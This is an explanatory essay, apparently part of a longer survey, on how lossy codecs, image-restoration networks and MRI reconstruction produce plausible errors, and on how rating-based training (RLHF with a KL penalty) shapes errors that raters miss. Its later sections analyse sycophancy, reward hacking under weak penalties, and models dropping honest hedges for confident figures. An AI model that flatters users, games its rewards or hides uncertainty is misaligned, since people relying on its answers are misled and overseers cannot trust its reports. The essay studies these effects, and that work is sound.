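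Speech codecs can make the same kind of error with words. Yi and Kim (2026), in *From Hallucination to Articulation*, studied "phoneme hallucination", in which a decoder produces a clean speech sound that the speaker never made. They built a codec that uses 187.5 bits per second, less than a seven-thousandth of the rate of a compact disc, and trained several versions on one person's voice. One version learned to preserve the words that a speech recognizer found in the original recording. Another used a more conventional method of preserving meaning. A different recognizer then got 4.6% of the words wrong for the first version, 11.2% for the second and 1.7% for uncompressed speech.

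Eleven audio experts compared two decoded versions of the speech with the original and rated them about equally similar to it. A standard automatic measure of sound quality gave the conventional version a slightly higher score. But 18 English speakers who judged how well the speech matched a written transcript clearly preferred the version with fewer wrong words. The experts probably rated the versions alike because Yi and Kim had asked them about overall similarity. The panels were small, but the result suggests that raters can miss errors even when they have the original to compare against, if the question directs their attention elsewhere.

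*NanoCodec* (2025) reports a similar split. Cutting a speech codec's bit rate from 1.78 to 1.1 kilobits per second raised the share of wrong characters in transcripts from 2.4% to 3.6%, while sound quality and voice likeness suffered less. Some failures of this kind come from poor training and can be fixed. *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) traced the apparent collapse of one type of codec to a wrong training setting. Once this was corrected, speech became harder to understand only gradually as each frame covered more speech sounds.

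### From noise to plausible substitutes

A codec's errors depend on what its decoder can produce. An MP3 decoder can produce almost any sound, so its rounding errors come out as hiss, bursts and warbles that don't belong in the music. The Xerox machines could only paste patches from the page, so a bad match came out as a wrong but well-printed character. A neural decoder trained to produce natural speech tends to turn an ambiguous code into a natural speech sound. The more a codec's output is confined to plausible content, the more plausible its errors look. There are exceptions, such as the neural codec that wrecks text. Some hidden errors are omissions, like the missing cross on the church tower.

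A chatbot is an extreme case, because it writes fluently whether or not it has the facts. If its errors resemble those of codecs with a strong model of their content, most should be wrong details of the right kind, such as a believable but incorrect canal length, or a real author credited with someone else's book. Errors in digits, names and words like "not" should be especially hard to notice, because they change the meaning much more than the look of the text.

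The Swedish Radio story suggests that raters would catch some of these errors if someone told them what to look for, even without more time or knowledge. This should work for a contradiction between two paragraphs, which anyone can see once they look for it. It would not help with the wrong length for the Suez Canal, because the rater needs a reference book to check it. If Yi and Kim's result applies here, even a rater with a reference book may miss that error when asked only which answer is better overall.

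Approved answers should also go wrong more often when people use them in ways the raters did not try. A rater may read a computer program and find it convincing, but its users will run it on unusual inputs. When one model summarizes a report and a second model writes advice from the summary, the second cannot reliably tell the first one's mistakes from the facts, much as later codecs in a radio chain encoded the noise from earlier ones along with the music. Errors should therefore build up along the chain, even if a rater would approve each step.

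None of these codecs learned from human ratings, though. Their plausible errors came from loose matching or from decoders built to produce realistic output. A base model can also write fluently before anyone rates its answers. So finding plausible errors in a chatbot would not show that ratings caused them, unless the base model answered the same questions without such errors.

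## Why can a more realistic output be a less accurate one?

A program that restores a damaged picture may have to choose between making it look realistic and making it accurate. Suppose a blurred photograph shows a house number that could be a 6 or an 8. The program can draw a smudge halfway between the two, which looks unrealistic but is never far from the original digit. Or it can draw a crisp 8, which looks realistic but is badly wrong if the number was a 6. Neural codecs sometimes produce crisp, incorrect details like this.

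Better engineering cannot always remove this conflict. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proved that the conflict can arise with any measure of accuracy when the damage has destroyed information.

### Two separate scores

In their setting, noise, blur or other damage turns an original picture *x* into a degraded version *y*. A program receives only *y* and produces a restoration *x̂*. The program's distortion is the average of Δ(*x*, *x̂*) over many pictures, where Δ can be the squared error or any other non-negative measure that is zero for a perfect copy.

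Perceptual quality depends on the distance between two distributions, *d*(*p*_X, *p*_X̂), and not on how closely a restoration matches its own original. *p*_X gives the probability of each possible picture among real ones, and *p*_X̂ gives the same for the program's outputs. A distance of zero means perfect perceptual quality.

Blau and Michaeli justify this definition with a guessing game. An observer looks at one picture, which is equally likely to be real or a restoration, and guesses which it is. The best possible observer is right with probability

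½ + ½ · *d*_TV(*p*_X, *p*_X̂),

where *d*_TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. At zero, the observer can do no better than toss a coin. This observer knows both distributions exactly, so the standard is stricter than any real person could apply.

A program can reach perfect perceptual quality by ignoring *y* and returning a real photograph of something else. Realism is therefore of little use unless the program is also reasonably accurate.

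### Why accuracy does not bring realism

The most accurate output can be unrealistic. For example, suppose the original is −1, 0 or 1, and the program receives it with random noise added. To minimize the squared error, the program should return the average of the three numbers, weighted by how probable each one is given the noisy value. This average might be 0.3, which is never the original. In the same way, the average of several sharp pictures is a blurry picture.

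Changing the measure of accuracy can remove the blur, but the most accurate outputs can still be unrealistic. If every wrong answer counts equally, the program should return the most probable candidate, so its output is always −1, 0 or 1. But when 1 and −1 are each more than about 1.65 times as common as 0, the most probable candidate is never 0. Each output is then a possible original, but the outputs as a whole differ from the originals because they never include 0.

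Blau and Michaeli added noise to a collection of images in which one eleventh were blank and the rest showed handwritten digits. A program that always chose the most probable original returned more and more blanks as the noise increased, because the blank was far more common than any particular image of a digit.

The general proof starts from the fact that the program receives only *y*. For each *y*, the most accurate program returns the output with the lowest expected distortion, given all the originals that could have led to *y*. If there is a single best output, the program returns it every time, although the originals behind that *y* vary. The outputs may still match the distribution of real pictures by chance. For example, if 0 never occurs in the three-number case, the program returns 1 and −1 equally often, which matches the originals. But a slight change in how often each *y* occurs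 can destroy such a match, because the best output for each *y* stays the same while the overall distributions of originals and outputs shift in different ways. Therefore, no measure of accuracy can guarantee realistic outputs across different situations.

The tradeoff is a curve that gives the best perceptual quality available at each permitted level of distortion. Blau and Michaeli showed that this curve is convex under a mild condition on *d*. Their argument combines two programs by choosing between them at random for each picture. The combination has the average of their distortions, and its distance from real pictures is at most the average of their distances. Because the curve is convex, a small gain in accuracy sacrifices the most realism when accuracy is already near its maximum, and the same holds for gains in realism.

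"The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff" compared 16 programs for enlarging small photographs on distortion (how far the output differs from the original image) and perceptual quality (how realistic it looks). None combined very low distortion with very high perceptual quality. Among the best programs, the more realistic ones were less accurate, while the others could still improve on both measures at once.

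### The price of realism in a simple case

Blau and Michaeli also show that when distortion means squared error, perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the lowest possible error, an increase of 3 decibels. A program can stay within this limit by sampling from the posterior, the probability distribution of originals that could have produced *y*. The sample and the true original are then two independent draws from the same distribution, so their average squared difference is twice the lowest possible error.

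An example in which the original is a single number shows where the doubling comes from. The number is drawn from a bell curve (Gaussian) with mean 0 and variance 1. The measurement *y* is that number plus independent noise, also with variance 1. Half of the measurement's variance is noise, so the most accurate estimate of the original is *y*/2.

| Method | Output | Variance of outputs | Mean squared error |
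|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | *y*/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rescaled measurement | 0.71*y* | 1 | 0.59 |
| Posterior sample | *y*/2 plus random noise of variance 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Random draw that ignores *y* | a random number of variance 1 | 1 | 2 |

The best estimates have only half the variance of the originals, so they cluster too closely around zero. A picture with this fault would look too smooth. The posterior sample adds noise, which restores the variance to 1 but also adds 0.5 to the error.

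The rescaled measurement achieves the same variance at a much lower price. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the lowest squared error possible at each level of realism:

*D*(*P*) = *D*\* + (*P*\* − *P*)², for *P* between 0 and *P*\*.

Here *P* is the permitted distance from the real distribution (measured as Wasserstein-2 distance), *D*\* is the error of the best estimate, and *P*\* is the distance of the best estimates from the real distribution. In the example, *D*\* is 0.5 and *P*\* is about 0.29, so perfect realism raises the error to about 0.59, an increase of 17%, compared with 100% for the posterior sample. Freirich and colleagues found that posterior sampling achieves perfect realism with the least possible error only when *y* determines some aspects of the original exactly and gives no information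 about the rest.

They also showed that averaging the outputs of the most accurate program and the best perfectly realistic one, in different proportions, gives every compromise in between. *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model* (2025) described a way to adjust the balance between accuracy and realism with one image-generating model.

An observer needs the measurements as well as the outputs to tell the last three methods in the table apart, even though one has more than three times the error of another. When the measurement is 2, the rescaling method always returns 1.41, whereas the originals behind that measurement average 1 and vary widely. Only the posterior sample still matches the originals when the observer has the measurements.

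### At least twice the uncertainty

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, adopted the stricter test and asked how unpredictable a program's errors become as its outputs approach perfection. Their measure of uncertainty is the entropy power of the error,

*N* = e^(2*h*/*d*) / (2πe),

where *d* is now the number of values in the picture and *h* is the entropy, which measures how widely the possible errors spread. For a single Gaussian number, the entropy power is simply the variance.

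The inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem is the entropy power of the original once *y* is known. It measures how much the damage has destroyed, and no program can get below it. In the Gaussian example it is 0.5. The main theorem shows that perfect perceptual quality requires at least twice the inherent uncertainty. In this example that minimum is 1, which is the figure for the posterior sample.

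To pass the stricter test perfectly, a program has to draw its output from the posterior, independently of the true original. The error is then the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution. A standard result called the entropy power inequality implies that the error's entropy power is at least the sum of theirs, or twice that of one draw. As quality drops below perfect, this minimum factor falls gradually from two towards one. It stays higher for pictures with more values, so a small gain in realism can increase the error's entropy power more in a large picture.

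The team tested these ideas on two tasks. In super-resolution, programs enlarged photographs that had been shrunk by a factor of four. In inpainting, programs filled in missing regions using diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. No program had both low uncertainty and high scores on automatic measures of perceptual quality, and programs with more uncertainty also had more distortion.

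These experiments are weaker evidence about invented content than the paper suggests. Entropy is very hard to estimate for whole pictures, so the paper uses an upper bound calculated from how the errors varied together. It also treats uncertainty and hallucination as almost the same, but its measure does not count false objects. The measured uncertainty would also rise if a program drew the wrong grain on a wooden table, an error few people would mind.

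### When the invented detail is in a patient

Doctors do mind when details in a scan are invented. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is slow because the scanner collects its data line by line. Skipping lines shortens the scan, but a program then has to fill in what is missing. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration point out that no later processing can recover details the scanner did not measure. They explain that a network may instead fill the gaps with patterns learned from other people. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), a review, links this to images that show anatomy the patient doesn't have and to images in which real disease disappears.

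Training for realism can cause such errors by itself. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to convert one type of brain scan into another. One method, CycleGAN, rewards a network for outputs that a second network cannot tell from real scans of the target type. The researchers varied the share of those real scans that showed tumours, from none to all. The network removed tumours from images of sick brains when the target scans were all healthy, and added tumours to images of healthy brains when the target scans all showed tumours.

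Networks that only minimized the error in each pixel were the least biased. They failed mainly when they were trained on scans without tumours and then had to convert scans with them. The comparison with CycleGAN is not quite fair, because the pixel-error networks learned from matched pairs of scans and CycleGAN did not. But a third method used both matched pairs and a realism test, and its errors also varied with the share of tumours in the training scans. The scans were synthetic, and Cohen, Luck and Honari called their example a caricature. They also used a classifier with 80% accuracy to spot tumours instead of asking doctors. Still, the experiment shows a weakness in judging scans by their realism, because a network learns what is realistic from its training scans, and the next patient's scan may not resemble those.

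The fastMRI challenges tested more practical methods. The organizers deleted about three quarters or seven eighths of the data from complete scans and invited teams to reconstruct the images. *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020) shows examples from the 2019 challenge, which used knee scans. A small bony growth was missing from all the leading reconstructions when about three quarters of the data was deleted, and a tear in the meniscus, the cartilage pad in the knee, disappeared at seven eighths.

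The 2020 challenge used brain scans. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020) report in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* that six radiologists compared the finalists' images with the complete scans. Some images contained false blood vessels, and others showed an abnormality as a normal-looking part of the brain, such as a groove in its surface. These images had scored well on structural similarity, a common automatic measure of how closely a picture matches the original. Several radiologists said that none of the images made from an eighth of the data would be acceptable.

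All five finalists trained their networks to match the complete scans rather than to look realistic, using structural similarity, in some cases combined with pixel error. Invented detail such as these false vessels can therefore appear even when accuracy is the only goal, if the measure of accuracy gives too little weight to a small vessel. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) names limited or biased training data as another cause of invented detail, alongside training to match a distribution.

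Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (2025) reports that a diffusion model tested on fast scans of newborns rarely removed structures but added slight ones in a small percentage of cases. The study did not check whether this would change a diagnosis. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes a way to make two well-known reconstruction networks hallucinate by altering their input. *HalluGen* (2025) planted false details in 1,450 brain images so that researchers can test whether measures of image quality detect them.

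Better-looking images do not always mislead doctors. *Evaluation of a deep learning-based reconstruction method for denoising and image enhancement* covers 38 patients with shoulder pain, whose scans used about 40% of the usual data. Two radiologists rated the network's images higher than conventional reconstructions, and the findings from the two versions agreed almost perfectly. The network had less to fill in than in the fastMRI challenges. However, both versions came from the same incomplete data, so the comparison could not reveal a tear that was missing from both.

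Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible error. As with hidden errors, whether an error counts depends on the user, since one that fools a patient may be obvious to a doctor. They show a CT scan to which a network had added two loops of bowel that did not exist. The image looks normal unless it is compared with the scan made from complete data, which a hospital using the faster method would not have. They argue that because ordinary artifacts such as streaks are easier to recognize than hallucinations, an AI device could lead to worse outcomes for patients than a conventional one even if it made fewer harmful errors.

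### Does the tradeoff apply to ratings?

A rater who doesn't know the length of the Suez Canal, much like a doctor without the complete scan, can judge only whether the output is plausible. But the perception-distortion tradeoff depends on two conditions that ratings often don't meet.

The tradeoff between realism and accuracy has one condition, which is that *y* must lack some information about the original. If *y* determines the original, the most accurate output is the original, which is also perfectly realistic. For a chatbot, *y* is the question together with everything the model has learned. A model that has firmly learned the canal's length loses no accuracy by stating it in polished prose. In arithmetic, the question alone determines the answer. A model may still get a long multiplication wrong, but the theorems cannot explain that error because they put no limit on how much the program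 can compute.

The other condition is that the outputs as a whole must match a distribution. Raters don't demand this, because they see one answer at a time, or a few side by side. Suppose that a model's training leaves it with two candidates for the canal's length, 193 kilometres with a probability of 60% and 139 with 40%, and that these probabilities are reliable. It could answer in several ways:

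| Answer | Chance of being exactly right | Plausible to the rater? |
|---|---|---|
| The weighted average, 171 km | 0% | Yes |
| A sample from the two candidates | 52% | Yes |
| Always the likelier candidate, 193 km | 60% | Yes |

To match the distribution, the model would have to sample its answers, which would lower its accuracy from 60% to 52%. But a rater has no reason to object if it outputs 193 every time. The same rater would also have accepted Blau and Michaeli's program that never returned a zero, since each of its outputs was a possible original. When answers are simply right or wrong, a model can therefore satisfy its raters and still be as accurate as its information allows. RLHF compares distributions only in the KL penalty, where the target is the base model's output rather than the truth.

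A reader can tell that a smudged digit is unreliable, but not that the average in the table is, because 171 kilometres looks just as exact as 193. In a chatbot's answer, the nearest thing to a smudge is a hedge, such as "somewhere between 139 and 193 kilometres". If raters prefer a single confident figure, training will favour one, and the sign of uncertainty will disappear, as it does when a restoration program replaces a smudge with a crisp 8. This would be close to concealment, because in some cases a visible gap in the answer would become a hidden error.

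Here the conflict would come from raters' preferences, which developers can change by telling raters to reward honest hedges. No instruction can add information to a blurred photograph. In text, the model can also write that it doesn't know the length, which is accurate and which a knowledgeable person might well write. For longer answers, it is unclear what distortion would mean. Granstedt and colleagues note that a language task usually has more than one satisfactory output, so there is no single original to measure against.

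The theorems therefore do not show that training on ratings must make a chatbot less accurate. They could explain part of a loss in accuracy, but only on questions where the model lacked the information. If the base model reliably gives 193 kilometres and the trained model gives 139, the model had the information before training on ratings, and the error needs another explanation.

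## What does training on ratings do to errors that do not affect the rating?

The objective of RLHF with a KL penalty has an exact solution. If training reached it, an error that never affects the rating would stay as common as it was before training among answers that look the same to raters. That is evidence for neglect, but not by itself for sacrifice or concealment. Real training departs from this solution in several ways, some of which can make hidden errors more common.

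### Reweighting the base model

With β again as the price of moving away from the base model, the solution for each prompt *x* is

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

Each output's new probability is its base probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by *Z*(*x*), the sum of these products, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

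*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) gives a short proof. Slightly increasing the probability of output *y* raises the reward by *r*(*x*, *y*) and the penalty by β(log(π/π₀) + 1), per unit of probability added. At the maximum, the reward increase minus the penalty increase must be the same for every output, because otherwise moving probability from one output to another would improve the total. So log(π/π₀) equals *r*/β plus a constant, which gives the formula.

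*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as a rule for updating beliefs, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. Evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well leaves their odds unchanged, so two outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the base model. Suppose the base model gives the length of the Suez Canal as 193 kilometres three times as often as 139, in answers that are otherwise identical. If raters score both answers equally because they cannot tell which length is right, the trained model will also give 193 three times as often.

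### Why hidden errors keep their share

An output can be split into *v*, everything the rater notices, and *h*, everything the rater misses. If the reward depends only on *v*, the exponential factor is the same for all outputs with the same appearance, so it cancels when we compare them:

π\*(*h* | *v*, *x*) = π₀(*h* | *v*, *x*).

The KL penalty keeps the hidden content behind each appearance unchanged. It is the sum of two terms, one for changing how often each appearance occurs and one for changing the hidden content behind a given appearance. The second kind of change does not increase the reward, so the ideal solution avoids it. Either replacing correct canal lengths with wrong ones or correcting the wrong ones would increase the penalty without increasing the reward.

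The result also holds for best-of-N, a simpler method that draws several answers from the base model and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the score depends only on appearance and ties are broken at random, the selection cannot favour either canal length.

### A worked example

The base model from the earlier example gives 70% correct answers, 20% visible errors and 10% hidden errors. Raters give every answer that looks right the same reward and a visible error 3β less, so training multiplies the weight of visible errors by exp(−3), or about 0.05. The three weights become 70, 1 and 10, and dividing each by their sum of 81 gives the new probabilities. The table also shows the results for a smaller reward gap and the limit as the gap grows.

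| Reward lost for a visible error | Correct | Visible errors | Hidden errors | All errors | Hidden share of errors | Wrong among answers that look right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 70% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 33% | 12.5% |
| β | 80.1% | 8.4% | 11.4% | 19.9% | 58% | 12.5% |
| 3β | 86.4% | 1.2% | 12.3% | 13.6% | 91% | 12.5% |
| No limit | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 12.5% |

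A slight preference among raters can produce a reward gap of 3β. If β is 0.1, the gap is 0.3, and under the Bradley-Terry model raters choose the answer that looks right only 57% of the time.

With that gap, training cuts the total error rate by more than half, but about 91% of the remaining errors are hidden, and one in eight answers that look right is still wrong. Someone who counted only the mistakes they caught would see the error rate fall from 20% to about 1%, and might trust the model far more than they should.

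Hidden errors also rise, from 10% of answers to 12.3%. Training reduces visible errors by almost 19 percentage points and replaces them with answers that look right, in the base model's ratio of seven correct answers to one hidden error. On a strict count, a few visible errors have turned into hidden ones. But the same thing would happen if someone discarded every visibly bad answer and asked the base model again. Concealment in any stronger sense would require hidden errors to make up more than 12.5% of the answers that look right (the last column of the table).

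That comparison has to be made separately for each question, because the average across questions can rise even when the ratio of hidden errors to correct answers stays the same on each one. Suppose the base model's answers to an easy question are 95% correct and 5% wrong in a hidden way. On a hard question, 20% are correct, 60% are visibly wrong and 20% have hidden errors. After all the visible errors are removed, half the answers to the hard question are correct and half have hidden errors, the same ratio as before. But across both questions, the share of right-looking answers that are wrong rises from 18% to 27.5%, because more of the right-looking answers now come from the hard question.

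### The same formula in lossy compression

Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, has a formula of the same shape. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe its central quantity as the minimum number of bits that a code must retain to keep the average distortion within a given limit. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, derives the best way to choose a reproduction *x̂* for an original *x*:

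*p*(*x̂* | *x*) = *Q*(*x̂*) · 2^(−λ*d*(*x*, *x̂*)) / *Z*(*x*).

Here *Q* is how often the code uses each reproduction overall, *d* is the distortion, and λ is larger when the limit on distortion is stricter. A reproduction's weight falls exponentially as its distortion grows. Replacing *Q* with the base model, *d* with lost reward and λ with 1/β gives the RLHF formula, except with 2 in place of *e*.

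However, the two formulas penalize different things. A lossy code must use few bits. Krishnamachari's smallest example compresses pairs of coin flips to one bit by keeping the first flip and discarding the second, so a quarter of the flips come out wrong on average. A chatbot can read the whole prompt, and the KL penalty penalizes divergence from the base model without limiting how much of the prompt the chatbot can use. In the worked example with a gap of 3β, that divergence is about 0.25 bits.

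*Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) shows that RLHF would become a rate-distortion problem if training replaced the fixed base model in the penalty with a single distribution of answers for all prompts, and chose that distribution as well. The best choice is the trained model's average output across prompts. The penalty then becomes the mutual information between prompts and answers, which is the number of bits that the answers reveal about the prompts.

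Perceptual coding and ideal RLHF treat unnoticed details differently. A codec that is short of bits discards details that nobody notices. If its distortion measure ignored canal lengths, the best code would keep no information about them. Ideal RLHF leaves whatever raters ignore as it was in the base model, which may have a canal's length right.

### When appearance is a clue to hidden errors

The invariance result applies separately to each appearance, but training changes how common each appearance is, so it can change the overall rate of hidden errors even if raters notice none of them. Suppose that half of the right-looking answers in the worked example are plain and half are detailed, and that 5% of the plain ones and 20% of the detailed ones are wrong. The average is still 12.5%. If raters like detail enough to add β to the reward, detailed answers become 2.7 times as common relative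 to plain ones, and the average rises to 16%. If the two error rates were swapped, the same preference would lower the average to 9%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule for such shifts. For any trait *g* of an output, ideal training changes its average by

Cov(*g*, exp(*r*/β)) / *Z*,

where Cov is the covariance over the base model's outputs. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in outputs with high exponential weights, whether or not raters care about the trait itself. The rule also gives the increase in hidden errors from 10% to 12.3% in the worked example, since an answer with a hidden error is never one of the visibly bad answers that lose weight.

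Shapira and colleagues applied the rule to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. A user might write that the canal is probably 139 kilometres long. Any rater can see whether the answer agrees, but only a rater who knows the length can see that agreeing is a mistake. The researchers took many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

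They then used best-of-N to test whether these scores predicted a model's behaviour. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer agree with the user more often on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less often on the others. On most questions, the truthful answer scored higher.

Shapira and colleagues add that the effect almost vanishes when the base model is confident, because it then rarely produces the agreeing answer. This understates the effect if the reward gap is large compared with β. If an agreeing answer has a base probability of 1% and its reward is 3β higher than the alternative's, its probability would rise to about 17%.

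Raters who occasionally catch an error can have an equally large effect in the other direction. Suppose one rater in ten knows the length of the canal. On average, a wrong length might then reduce the reward by a tenth as much as a visible error does, or 0.3β in the worked example, which would lower the wrong length's weight by about a quarter. With β ten times smaller and the same rewards, the weight would fall to 5% of its original value, and hidden errors would make up less than 1% of answers. This would require the reward model to learn the right lengths from a small number of informed judgments. Lowering β does not produce this correction for errors that no rater ever catches.

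### When training misses the ideal solution

In the formula, the probability of each output can be adjusted separately. A training algorithm instead adjusts parameters shared across outputs, using the limited number of answers that the model writes. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that standard training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. Otherwise, its probability falls only if other outputs become more likely or the model generalizes from similar outputs.

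Researchers trained a small model to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or pieces of words), so they could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first, then barely reduced it further, because the model had almost stopped producing swear words to learn from. Even visible errors can therefore remain at a low rate that the formula would not predict.

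Generalization can also change hidden errors, because the parameters that produce them also produce other answers. If raters reject an answer that says the canal is 9 kilometres long, the update might make the model guess less often, which would also reduce wrong answers of 139 kilometres. Or it might teach the model to guess more plausible numbers, which would conceal its errors. We cannot tell from the formula which will happen. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a model has limited effort to divide between visible and hidden quality.

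Some common training code does not optimize for the ideal solution. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined four ways of adding a KL penalty, which programs have to estimate from samples. Only one of them, which subtracts a simple estimate from the reward, pushed the model in the right direction on average. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, uses one of the other three. In another of the three, the penalty's effect averages out to zero, so in theory the model should train as if there were no penalty. In tests on mathematics problems, two of the three faulty versions made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

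The goal of training can also differ from that of RLHF. Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has been shown a correct answer. The copy favours answers like the one it was shown, and these are usually of a common kind. Even perfect training can therefore widen the gap in probability between two equally correct answers, whereas ideal RLHF would preserve the ratio of their probabilities.

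### Weak or missing penalties

Developers do not always use a KL penalty. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that even without one, a model usually stays fairly close to the base model, because it starts there and developers rarely train it until it stops changing. But without the penalty, nothing prevents the hidden content from changing.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses the case where a grader accepts or rejects each output. As β approaches zero, the ideal solution approaches the base model with rejected outputs removed (the last row of the table above). At exactly zero, every model whose outputs are all accepted gets the same perfect score. So if the grader cannot tell the two canal lengths apart, a model that always gives 139 scores the same as one that always gives 193.

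A weak penalty can also make a model lose variety, because a real model may be unable to match the ideal solution exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect models on a toy problem with three acceptable outputs. One keeps those outputs in the base model's proportions, and 93% of its outputs are accepted. The other puts 88% of its probability on a single output, and 98% of its outputs are accepted. When β is below about 0.06, the second model scores higher, so training would favour it even though it has lost most of the base model's variety.

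*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty opposes. Training favors common outputs because the model produces them more often and so reinforces them more often. Narrowing may therefore remove the wrong length if the base model usually gives the right one, but it may make the error permanent if the base model usually gives the wrong one.

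A small β also magnifies every other influence on the reward. In the example where raters like detail, making β ten times smaller would make almost all the answers detailed, and 20% of those would be wrong. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller penalties to more reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people wanted. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports that when a grader makes random mistakes, even a tiny penalty keeps the model from collapsing completely into bad outputs, though it can still come very close.

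A strong penalty preserves visible errors along with the rest of the model's original behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports tests of a small model with β between 0.001 and 0.3. On one task, the model trained with the strongest penalty kept about as much variety as it had at the start and solved 83% of the problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, it solved only 21% with the same penalty, compared with 82% when it was instead trained by a method that had it practise correct solutions it had found earlier.

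Losing variety in a model's answers can also make errors harder to detect. Korbak and colleagues note that people can use a model's full range of answers to measure its uncertainty. Someone who asks the base model about the canal ten times might sometimes get 193 and sometimes 139, and decide to look it up. If training has narrowed the model's answers to 139, all ten will agree.

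## When does a model gain by giving up quality that raters cannot see?

A model gains from giving up quality that raters cannot see only when this frees something it can use to improve what they notice. Getting the length of the Suez Canal wrong does not by itself improve a model's rating. If raters can't tell the right figure from the wrong one, ideal RLHF gives the model no incentive to replace one with the other. A codec that is short of bits does gain, because it can use bits saved on inaudible sounds to encode audible ones. Economists have studied the same tradeoff in workers, whose time and attention are limited.

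### Paying workers for what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill students for the tests and neglect what the tests did not measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Some teachers also cheated. In 1989, one in South Carolina gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

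In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can reward only what it can measure. The main version assumes that the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, not on how it is divided. For a teacher, each hour of test drills then makes an hour of anything else more tiring. Higher pay for drills therefore draws effort away from class discussion, even if discussion isn't penalized.

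Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even if one task is easy to measure and workers respond strongly to pay. The case for rewarding one task weakens as another task that competes with it for attention becomes harder to measure. Employers can also split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another.

Training an AI without ratings would be the closest equivalent to paying a fixed wage, and using a strong KL penalty would resemble paying a small bonus. But the argument depends on tasks competing for effort, and fatigue does not create that competition in a chatbot.

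### Leaving something out of the goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) makes a similar argument about machines. It describes the world by a list of attributes that people value. More of any attribute makes people better off but uses up a limited resource, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. A machine maximizes a proxy, an objective that counts some attributes and ignores the others. The paper's first theorem states that if the machine settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its minimum.

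To see why, suppose the machine had settled on a final state where an ignored attribute was above its minimum. Lowering that attribute a little would free some of the resource without affecting the proxy. The machine could then raise its score by using the freed resource to increase an attribute that the proxy counts, so the state could not have been final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible course from an invented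 starting point, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare capacity used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Maximizing the proxy helps at first because the system has spare capacity, and revenue and engagement start low. After the third row, the proxy keeps rising while the total falls.

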